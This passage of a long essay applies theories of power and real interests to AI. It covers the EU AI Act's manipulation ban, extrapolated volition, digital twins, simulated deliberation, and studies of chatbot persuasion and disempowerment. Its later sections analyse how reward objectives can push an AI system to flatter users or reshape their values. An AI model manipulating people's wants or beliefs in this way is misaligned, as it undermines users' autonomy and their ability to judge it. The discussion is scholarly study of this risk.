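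The rule doesn't apply to every belief that power produces. A strict school may teach children arithmetic by force, but arithmetic is not a justification of the school. The rule also doesn't show that a power is unjustified. It removes one piece of evidence, and the employers may have others. They could point out that she would otherwise starve. Whether this is a good defence depends on her options and on what counts as a decent life, which takes the argument back to Nussbaum and Pettit.

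A bigger difficulty is that governments everywhere teach children to approve of their government. Democracies make school compulsory, and the schools teach that democracy is good. If Williams's rule discounts a subject's belief in the king, it seems to discount a citizen's belief in elections too. The natural reply is that a democracy also lets its citizens hear the case against it, so their approval has survived some criticism. This difference is real but one of degree, and an observer has to judge how much criticism is enough.

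The programme in Andhra Pradesh raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The government persuaded village women to adopt new standards of hygiene, and by those standards the programme succeeded. If officials cited the women's approval as proof that the programme was justified, Williams would have reason to be suspicious. But approval that is worthless as evidence on its own may still be correct, and in the case of clean water officials could easily check by counting cases of dysentery.

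### Intruding on the places where people form their interests

In a 1987 article in the journal *Inquiry*, David West proposed applying the process test to the activities in which people develop wants, rather than to single beliefs. He called these activities *formative practices* and counted an influence on them as power only if it is unwanted. He thought radicals who treat people as deluded risk denying that those people are fully autonomous, and that Lukes had not guarded against this.

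West wanted these practices to be ones people actually engage in, rather than the idealised discussion he associated with Habermas. He also thought they should involve the whole person, not just the intellect. In Gary they might include drinking with workmates, singing in a church choir and arguing at union meetings. If the company put informers in the union hall, men would stop saying what they thought, and some might eventually stop thinking it. An observer could object to the informers without claiming to know what the men would have concluded if the informers had not been there.

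This is an attractive way to avoid paternalism, and it suits groups better than most other tests, since people rarely work out alone what they want. But "unwanted" can mean two things. If it means that the men object to informers, the test is easy to apply but useless for the third dimension of power, where people do not object. The servant may welcome her employers' guidance and resent anyone who tries to protect her from it. If it means that people *would* object if they understood what was happening, the observer again has to predict what they would say under better conditions. West avoids telling B what is good for her only by relying on B to recognise an intrusion.

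### A legal test for manipulation

Legislators cannot wait for philosophers to settle which influences are acceptable, and the European Union has settled the matter for one kind of case by combining a process test with a test of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and non-binding guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban down into its elements, which amount to four conditions:

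1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is reasonably likely to be significant harm to them or to somebody else.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a practice that fails any of them is outside the ban. Suppose a chatbot pretends to be a lonely man's old friend and talks him into putting his savings into a worthless fund. That probably meets all four conditions. The Act would not forbid the same chatbot from tricking him into joining a choir, because that impairs his decision but does him no significant harm. It also would not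 forbid an honest advertisement that persuades him to take up smoking, because the advertisement may lead to serious harm but does not deceive him.

Under the EU AI Act, manipulation does not have to be deliberate. The European Commission originally proposed covering only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text includes the word "purposefully", but DLA Piper reports that under the guidelines it is enough that the system uses such techniques, even if no person intended to deceive.

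The Act also contains a small counterfactual, since an authority has to consider what people would otherwise have decided. This is much easier to establish than what B would choose in a life free of domination, because the authority compares the same person with and without one technique. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines require only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. With many users, a company or a regulator could even run an experiment that exposes only some of them to the technique.

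Harm is the part of the test that requires a view of people's interests. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the guidelines define significant harm broadly, as including physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. This resembles a short version of Nussbaum's list, confined to things that nearly everyone wants to avoid. The combination deals quite well with the charge of paternalism. People may still knowingly ruin themselves, and the authorities need not investigate every flattering sales pitch. Privacy World reports that *dark patterns*, designs that trick website users (for example, by hiding the button that cancels a subscription), also count only if they are likely to cause significant harm.

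But legislators have made the ban manageable by leaving out much of what worried Lukes. It does not cover a system that manipulates people without injuring their health, minds or finances, even though they lose some control over their own decisions, which Pettit and West would both count as a wrong. The Act also presupposes a decision that somebody can compare with the one the person would otherwise have made, and the servant may never have made such a decision. Her employers influenced her a little every day for years, until she wanted what they wanted, and an investigator who examined any one of those days would probably find nothing to forbid.

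## Using AI to predict what people would want

An authority enforcing the EU's AI Act only has to estimate what people would have decided without one manipulative technique. Lukes's test requires estimating much more, such as what the servant would choose if her employers had not spent years shaping her wants. So far, observers have had to infer such choices from elections, religious conversions and comparisons between cities. If an AI system could predict these choices reliably, the test would become closer to a measurement. The observer would describe a person and a set of freer conditions, and the system would predict that person's choice.

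### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI that would act on predictions like these for humanity as a whole. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out, from knowledge of the actual person, what a better-placed version of that person would want.

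Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, the extrapolation would drop his wish to kill. The AI would also assume that people had "grown up farther together", because Yudkowsky does not want to know what someone would decide alone in a padded cell. It would then act where the resulting wishes cohere, meaning that many people hold them firmly and few firmly oppose them. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

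Lukes's test imagines B freer but no better informed, so it gives the wrong answer about people who smoked before anybody suspected the danger. Yudkowsky's conditions cover those smokers because they include knowing more, but none of them removes anybody's power. If the servant's upbringing settled what she cares about, she could know every fact about her employers, think for a thousand years and still want to serve them. The condition about the people we wish we were could even make matters worse. If her employers taught her to be ashamed of wanting a home of her own, she may wish she didn't want one, and the extrapolation would drop that desire just as it dropped Fred's wish to kill Steve.

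Yudkowsky avoids Bradshaw's objection that B would be choosing in an empty world, because people in his scheme grow up together, but he then has to say which social influences to include. He says people's volitions should settle this too, so that each is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This is consistent, but a servant who trusts her employers would presumably wish to include their influence.

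Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would agree at once about the diamond, so the distance is short. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping one another should stay at short distances. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition over his protests. This is a better safeguard than Lukes's in 1974, since Fred himself keeps the right to refuse. But Yudkowsky does not simply apply it to a very powerful AI, because he thinks an AI that carried out its owner's fatal wish whenever he insisted would not be helping him.

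Most later writers on AI have been wary of the proposal. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the whole problem of extrapolation must be solved before anyone can use it, and proposes starting from standards that people can check today, such as accuracy and honesty. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal that an AI could discover. It cites a story of Yudkowsky's in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist learn that they share a single extrapolated volition. Nobody knows whether real fundamentalists and atheists would turn out to share one, however long they thought.

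### Building a model of one person

Present systems attempt something much smaller. A *digital twin*, in the sense used in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), is a model built from one individual's real answers to answer new questions as that person would. Developers usually put the person's interview, survey answers or records into the instructions given to a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. They can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on the person's own material. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that instructions can guide a model's surface behaviour but do much less to change its underlying patterns of reasoning, which fine-tuning can alter.

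The best-known study began in 2024 and now includes results from Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes. The model then had to reproduce each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions without having seen those answers.

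Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. A model given only people's demographic details did hardly better, at 60.4%, but one given both their interviews and their other survey answers reached 72.8%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The best model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between predicting the same answer for everyone and matching people's own consistency.

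The simulations were worse at predicting how people played economic games than at predicting their opinions. More information about people did not improve the predictions for the games, and no simulation was more accurate than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Lukes's test concerns what people would choose when something is at stake, so this failure probably matters more for his purposes than the success with opinions.

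Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tried harder questions. They took 1,784 people who had already answered over 500 questions, built a digital twin of each, and ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629. The twins averaged 0.748, not significantly better than the 0.746 for simulations given only people's demographic details. The twins did better at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's answers, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence, against 0.145 for demographics alone.

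The two studies' results differ partly because of what they asked. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Newer models may also have helped. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks and found that their best simulations agreed with the person they were simulating 73% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. Simulations based only on demographics agreed more often with the generic simulation than with the person. This check matters because a model can do well on average by predicting what most people say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality predictions, found that many models did this.

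A twin built from a long interview is therefore a fair guide to how the interviewee would answer familiar kinds of questions in their present circumstances.

### What a patient would have chosen

When a patient loses the capacity to decide, the law in many places already requires relatives to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to follow that decision. A computer could help only with answering the counterfactual question.

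In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) cite research in which relatives did only slightly better than chance at predicting what patients would want when it was medically unclear which treatment was best. The paper begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier suggested predicting such preferences from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics replied that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers to predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how far they would want their family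 to decide.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, reports a later test of a related system. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. This is good evidence that a predictor could help families, though this one used conventional statistical learning rather than a fine-tuned language model.

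Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages reveal what she would have wanted, her family should read them, with their dates and context, and would gain nothing from a model's imitation of her. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say, but in her voice, so the family mistakes a guess for her opinion. Marchegiani proposes instead that an AI system search the patient's messages and show the family the relevant passages word for word.

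The dilemma is slightly too simple, because evidence can be scattered. A hundred remarks about pain, independence and church may together suggest a choice that no single remark reveals, and a model might combine them better than a tired husband could. But the objection is stronger for Lukes's purposes than in medicine, because the servant's letters contain only wants she formed in her employers' house. If they don't show how she would live elsewhere, a model has to infer that from other people's lives.

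In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody can fully validate such predictions. The patient cannot be asked while she is incapacitated, she may die without recovering, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues suggest putting hypothetical cases to healthy people and comparing their answers with what relatives and models predict. They also suggest studying patients shortly before they lose capacity. These are sensible tests, although healthy people are guessing how they will feel when ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

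The predictor tries to recover preferences the patient had before the accident, but the servant has no preferences from an earlier, freer time to recover. Records of people's choices also reflect the conditions in which they made them. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes partly to historical mistrust of medicine and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on these records may correctly predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation, and his doctors should do as he would have wished. But the prediction doesn't show what he would want if hospitals had always treated people like him well.

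### Two models that fit the same answers

Better data of the same kind would not remove this difficulty, because two models can match every answer people have ever given and still make different predictions about what people would choose in conditions nobody has lived in.

Suppose an observer scores the steelworker's support for a smoke ordinance as *S* = *h* − *jJ* − *fF*, and the steelworker supports the ordinance if *S* is above zero. The term *h* is how much he wants clean air. *J* is 1 if he might lose his job because of the ordinance and 0 otherwise, and *j* is how much that risk matters to him. *F* is 1 if a single company dominates the city and 0 otherwise, and *f* is how far such a company's influence has turned him against raising the issue.

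In 1950s Gary, *J* and *F* are both 1 for everybody. Suppose the observer knows that *h* is 2 and finds that the man opposes the ordinance with a score of −1. Then *j* and *f* must add up to 3, but the observer can't tell how much each contributes. In one model *j* is 3 and *f* is 0, so he is worried about his job and the company has not affected his thinking. In the other *j* is 0 and *f* is 3, so the company's influence accounts for all of his opposition. Both models predict his answers in Gary perfectly. If the company's influence were removed but the risk to his job remained, the first model would still give −1, so he would oppose the ordinance, while the second would give 2, so he would support it.

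This is a small version of the disagreement between Baldwin and Lukes. Interviewing every worker in Gary would give a more exact estimate of the sum of *j* and *f*, but it wouldn't show how much of the sum is *j* and how much is *f*. Even East Chicago doesn't help much, because a city with several steel companies offers other jobs as well as freedom from a dominant employer, so *J* and *F* are both lower there. The observer needs a case where one changes and the other doesn't. If somebody guaranteed the jobs of some randomly chosen workers and they still opposed the ordinance, that would be evidence against the first model.

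The limit is therefore not absolute. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because they have tested steel and concrete separately and have a good theory of how the two combine. An observer who had tested separately how workers respond to safer jobs, better information and weaker employers could reasonably forecast how they would respond to all three together. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of testimony from other people, including servants who left. But using that testimony means assuming that this servant would respond as they did, and people who leave are probably different from those who stay.

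No experiment can show what a servant shaped since infancy would have wanted after a different upbringing, because nobody can bring her up again. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a complete reading of a person's brain. That reading would rule out many models of her that merely fit her answers, but it would still leave open what her brain would have been like after another childhood, and which childhood the AI should simulate.

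### Simulated reflection

If researchers cannot give the servant a different past, they might at least simulate her thinking things over. They could check such simulations against deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The results show how real people changed their minds.

Wali and Tayyab's *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared simulations by five language models with the responses of 526 registered voters who met in 2019 for a poll called America in One Room. The models were given the voters' demographic details and the same kind of balanced briefing the voters had received. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21. In simulations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.50, although that model had reproduced the voters' opinions before the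 briefing. In simulations by three other models it fell by between 1.04 and 1.42, and in those by the fifth it barely changed. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both of the models they tested this way.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the voters talked to one another while the simulated voters only read. The models were also older and had only 13 facts about each person. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used mostly newer models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, let them debate, and had no more success. It simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Of the real panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to finish them at the start and 59.2% at the end. Six models each simulated 498 respondents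 from their real records, and initial support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%. After the debates, a majority opposed finishing them in all six simulations. The records held only five facts about each person, and the debates were much more limited than the real three-day session, so simulations with more data and fuller debates might do better.

The simulated citizens exchanged polite and relevant arguments, but these seem to have had little effect on the result. When Jang and colleagues ran the same simulations without letting participants see what the others had written, the final figures differed by at most nine points. They also gave each simulated citizen an argument against its position and changed only the argument's stated source. Between 81% and 93% changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement. Fewer changed sides when it was attributed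 to another participant than when no source was given.

Wording and order matter in other experiments too. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion. Asking a model to play that person, instead of judging from outside, systematically changed its mistakes. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Claude model and a GPT model debated moral dilemmas. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did. In the simulated medical case of *Ask WhAI* (2025), it mattered whether the patient met sceptical or open-minded specialists first.

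Real people are also sensitive to order. Sobel's ideal judge, who lives one life after another, has the same problem. Even a perfect simulation of the steelworker might support the ordinance after hearing the doctor first and oppose it after hearing the mill manager first. He would then have no single considered preference to discover. Yudkowsky calls such unpredictability *spread*, and wants his AI to hold back where there is too much of it. But present models often have different sensitivities from people, so an observer cannot tell whether the spread comes from the steelworker or the software.

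Other work supports this. *HugAgent* (2025) found that models could recover what a particular person believed reasonably well, but struggled to predict how new evidence would change it. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), AI twins of 341 people were more easily swayed by other people's opinions than the people themselves had been. Averages may be easier to predict. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested six models on how readers responded to comments from an online debating forum. Only one model erred systematically in one direction, though the errors about individuals were considerable. This would be encouraging for an observer who wanted to know about steelworkers in general, but the Korean averages were far off.

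### The case for simulating anyway

A sociologist who says that the steelworker would mind the smoke if he were freer usually doesn't specify what "freer" means. Anyone who runs a simulation has to specify the conditions, such as whether U.S. Steel still owns the mill and whether the local paper still depends on the company's advertising. Critics can inspect these choices and rerun the simulation with their own. Some designs also let them inspect the assumptions about the person. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) represents a person's views as a small network, in which a belief such as "short videos shorten attention spans" makes another, such as "social media make people stupid", more or less likely. A language model turns each message into changes in the network, and critics can identify any link they think is wrong.

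This partly answers Polsby's complaint that no behaviour could count against claims about real interests. An observer could publish a forecast of what people in Gary would support if the company guaranteed their jobs, then wait to see whether it was right. If the observer's forecasts kept failing, others could stop trusting them.

An observer can also run a simulation under hundreds of conditions, varying how many employers the city has, how much the workers know about their lungs and who speaks first at the meeting. If the steelworker chose cleaner air in nearly all of these versions, the conclusion would not depend on one observer's idea of relative autonomy.

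Agreement is good evidence only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. In the Korean study, all six models ended with a majority on the same wrong side. Models also agree too easily with one another. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups about a logic puzzle, starting each simulated member from a real participant's first answer. In the comparisons that best matched how people and models took part, the simulated groups reached full agreement between 34 and 44 percentage points more often than the human ones, and their agreement did not indicate that they had the right answer. This is a difficulty for any scheme that, like Yudkowsky's, relies on finding where extrapolated wishes converge.

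Simulations may be most useful when the person concerned sees the results. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments that people can consider for themselves. If a model predicts that the steelworker would support an ordinance once he had seen the medical figures, he can be shown the figures. If he still doesn't support it, the prediction was wrong. This use of simulation keeps predictions within the short distance from a person's present wishes that Yudkowsky recommends between friends.

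### Which faults prediction could repair

A good predictor would help most with the practical faults of Lukes's test. It would make the vagueness of "relative" autonomy manageable, because it could easily make predictions for many degrees of autonomy. It could also offer a forecast before anyone had to decide whether to hold the first village election. It could account for differences in situation by forecasting what the freer servant would advise the actual one to do.

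Present AI systems do only part of this. They are most reliable at predicting what people would want if they learned a few facts but otherwise stayed much the same. In such cases it is also easiest to ask the people themselves, but AI can cover many more of them. If researchers informed a few hundred steelworkers and recorded what they then chose, a model trained on the results might predict the choices of thousands of others. These predictions would still be other-ascription, but researchers would know their error rate.

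Prediction cannot supply knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the danger of smoking in 1920. It also cannot settle which influences to remove. Somebody has to tell the system whether to leave out the priest, the union organiser or the company's publicist, and if the system made that choice itself, somebody would still need to defend the rule it applied. Benton's question also remains, because a devout villager who trusts obedience more than freedom could accept a perfect forecast of what his son would freely choose and still deny that this choice had anything to do with his son's good.

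Greater accuracy might even make it harder to believe that the person choosing is still B. A crude model of the servant raised in freedom would resemble the actual servant because it would have little other information to use, but an accurate one would describe a woman with different friends, perhaps a different faith, and no memory of the house where the actual servant has spent her life. The servant could reasonably reply that the forecast, even if correct in every detail, was about somebody else.

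## When AI changes the wants it is judged by

An AI system that can forecast what the servant would want can usually talk to her too. Suppose it forecasts that she would be happier living on her own, and then persuades her to want that. The forecast comes true, but that is no longer evidence that the system understood her. Lukes worried in 1974 about rulers who teach their subjects to be grateful, so he counted people's approval only if they reached it independently of the power in question. That independence is harder to secure when the same system informs people, advises them and records what they say they want.

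### Changed beliefs, changed wants and reliance

A chatbot could change a steelworker's beliefs by convincing him that a smoke ordinance would close the mill. It could change his wants by leading him to care less about living to old age. He might also come to rely on it, routinely asking it how to vote instead of thinking about the question himself, even if his beliefs and wants stayed the same.

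The largest experiments have measured opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) reports experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

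Other techniques were less effective. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Models told to recast the issue in terms of people's moral values did worse than models told only to persuade. This suggests that the models mainly influenced what people believed about an issue, and had much less effect on what they cared about.

Training a model to persuade also made it more persuasive. In one method, the system produced at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports the researchers' estimate that a system combining every effective technique would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 if they disagreed at the start. Such a system would also be less accurate. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*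 (Science News) reports that the accuracy of one OpenAI model fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the researchers told it to rely on facts.

The other large study of 2025, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, was about elections. More than 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that people moved two to three points out of 100 towards the model's candidate, more than political advertising usually achieves. In Canada and Poland, people moved roughly ten points towards a candidate they had liked less, but Science News reports that the chats seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

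About a third of the effect in the American election study remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with one model also remained after a month. But the participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and outside a laboratory they would also have heard from the other side. A lasting change of opinion is also not necessarily a change in what someone wants, since a person whose support for a new railway rises by ten points may only have learned something about railways.

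*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying wants by looking at ordinary use. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the team used the company's models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Under the paper's definition, an exchange is disempowering if it leaves people with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are "inauthentic to their values", or with actions that do not fit those values. One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely tell her that the land is scrub, press her without her noticing to put economic needs above the forest she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

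It is hard to tell which values are hers. Sharma and colleagues define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, and they hold that people have to discover these for themselves. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For values, this meant how far users handed moral judgements over to the AI, for instance by asking it whether they were good people. The researchers counted a judgement or action as actually distorted only if the same conversation contained a sign of distortion, such as regret. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

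By this measure, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort value judgements. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%. They found no case where a value judgement had actually been distorted.

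The zero means very little, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone whose values had really changed would have no reason to express regret. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them too, but the researchers could still identify them by comparing their beliefs with the facts, which is not possible for values. The method can therefore detect a person who gives in to the AI and soon recovers, but it will miss the contented servant, as Lukes's critics would have predicted.

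The evidence about reliance is more direct. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, or told it that they could not make a decision and just cried. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. They may like being told what to do, or may have been grateful for help in a crisis. The finding matters because developers use such ratings to train models. The researchers also tested a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

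### Ten hours of X or Y

Suppose the servant has ten free hours a week to divide between two activities, X and Y. At first an hour of X is worth 3 to her and an hour of Y is worth 1. An AI system can change her values so that an hour of X is worth 1 and an hour of Y is worth 4. If she spends all ten hours on X, the week scores 30 by her initial values and 10 by her later ones. If she spends them all on Y, it scores 10 by her initial values and 40 by her later ones.

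Developers who reward the system for her satisfaction at the end of the week give it an incentive to change her values. She chooses X and ends with 30 if it leaves her values alone, but chooses Y and ends with 40 if it changes them. This can happen without anyone intending it. By her initial values she has lost 20 points, but she no longer holds those values, so she will not complain.

Whether this is bad depends on what X and Y are. Suppose X is visiting her sister and Y is watching videos sold by the company that runs the system. The company has manipulated her, and her satisfaction makes the manipulation worse because she will not try to get her old life back.

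Suppose that X is extra unpaid work for her employers, who raised her to value pleasing them above all else, and Y is training to be a bookkeeper. A radical would say that the system has freed her from a want that domination instilled. On this view, her employers' power produced the 3 she once gave to an hour of service, so the loss of 20 points by that measure hardly matters.

The numbers are the same in both stories, and in each she would have refused the change beforehand but is glad of it afterwards. Under a rule that uses only her values and hours, both changes must therefore be acceptable or both unacceptable. Measuring how strongly she would have objected, or how long her new values last, would not help, because those figures could also be the same in both stories. To distinguish them, an observer needs other facts, such as how she came to value service, who profits from the videos,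 and whether bookkeeping would let her support herself.

Even to compare 30 with 40, developers have to assume that a point of satisfaction means the same before and after the change, and her behaviour cannot confirm this. If her later values were 0.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 4, she would make exactly the same choices, but ten hours of Y would score only 20 and the system would not change her wants.

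### Which of a person's values should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem in general. Researchers often describe an AI system with a model called a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed *reward function* scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the "cognitive state" of the person judging the step, meaning everything that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well as the world, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same step can therefore receive different scores depending on her cognitive state when she judges it.

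Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The servant's week is ambiguous because her initial values favour X throughout and her later values favour Y. They also observe that one can retell such a case, without changing its mathematics, so that the influence seems welcome rather than sinister.

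Developers who build a system for her must decide which values to use when scoring each hour. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to the servant. It assumes that she would keep her initial values without the system, and that changing her takes one hour, which she spends on Y while still preferring X.

| Objective | What scores each hour | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
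| Real-time reward | The values she holds during that hour | Changes her, since 1 + (9 × 4) = 37 beats 30 |
| Final reward | The values she ends with | Changes her, since 40 beats 30 |
| Initial reward | The values she started with | Leaves her, since 30 beats 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the system | Leaves her, since 30 beats 10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The values she holds during that hour, but the system may not alter them | Leaves her |
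| Myopic reward | The values she holds now, looking one hour ahead | Leaves her, since 3 beats 1 |
| Privileged reward | Values that somebody has picked as the correct ones | Depends on which values |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could have; none may do worse than if the system did nothing | Leaves her, since each hour of Y costs 2 points by her initial values |

The objectives that change her are similar to ones already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that real-time reward resembles what recommender systems pursue when they maximise clicks over a long period. Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people read answers and say which they prefer. Both comparisons simplify how companies build these systems, but a chatbot rewarded for answers that readers prefer can gain by flattering them as well as by answering well.

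Making a system less far-sighted is only a partial remedy. Suppose changing the servant took five hours instead of one. Under real-time reward, a system that planned ten hours ahead would expect 5 + (5 × 4) = 25 from changing her and 30 from leaving her as she is, so it would leave her. A system that planned twenty hours ahead would expect 5 + (15 × 4) = 65 from changing her and 60 from leaving her, so it would change her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change. If the changed person yields a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her. But a short-sighted system has an incentive to show clickbait, because the reward comes at once and the annoyance that drives users away comes after the period the system plans for.

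Judging by initial values is an imperfect protection, because it can lead a system to resist changes it did not cause. Suppose a friend from an evening class persuades the servant, without any help from the system, that she would enjoy bookkeeping. A system that still scores her week by her initial values has an incentive to talk her back into service. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". A system judged by initial values may also change a person's wants itself. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

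The natural shifts objective uses the values a person would have had if the system had done nothing. This works in the story about the videos because the servant would have kept visiting her sister. In the story about bookkeeping, her employers would still shape what she wants if the system did nothing, so the objective treats their influence as natural. Lukes's observers face the same problem when they decide whose influence to remove, but here the developers have settled it by removing only their own.

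Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD, which allows a system to act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing. For the servant, that rules out even one hour of bookkeeping. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may often recommend inaction. They conclude that developers must either be very cautious or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. More accurate prediction would not help, because they already assume that the system knows exactly how people's values would respond to it.

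### When shaping people's wants is legitimate

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think it is a mistake to try to leave people's preferences alone. People are more willing to have a medical treatment when a doctor tells them how many patients survive rather than how many die, so even asking them what they want affects the answer. Schools deliberately teach children to value fairness and tolerance, and doctors try to change what addicts want. Few people regard an addict's craving as a preference that others should leave alone.

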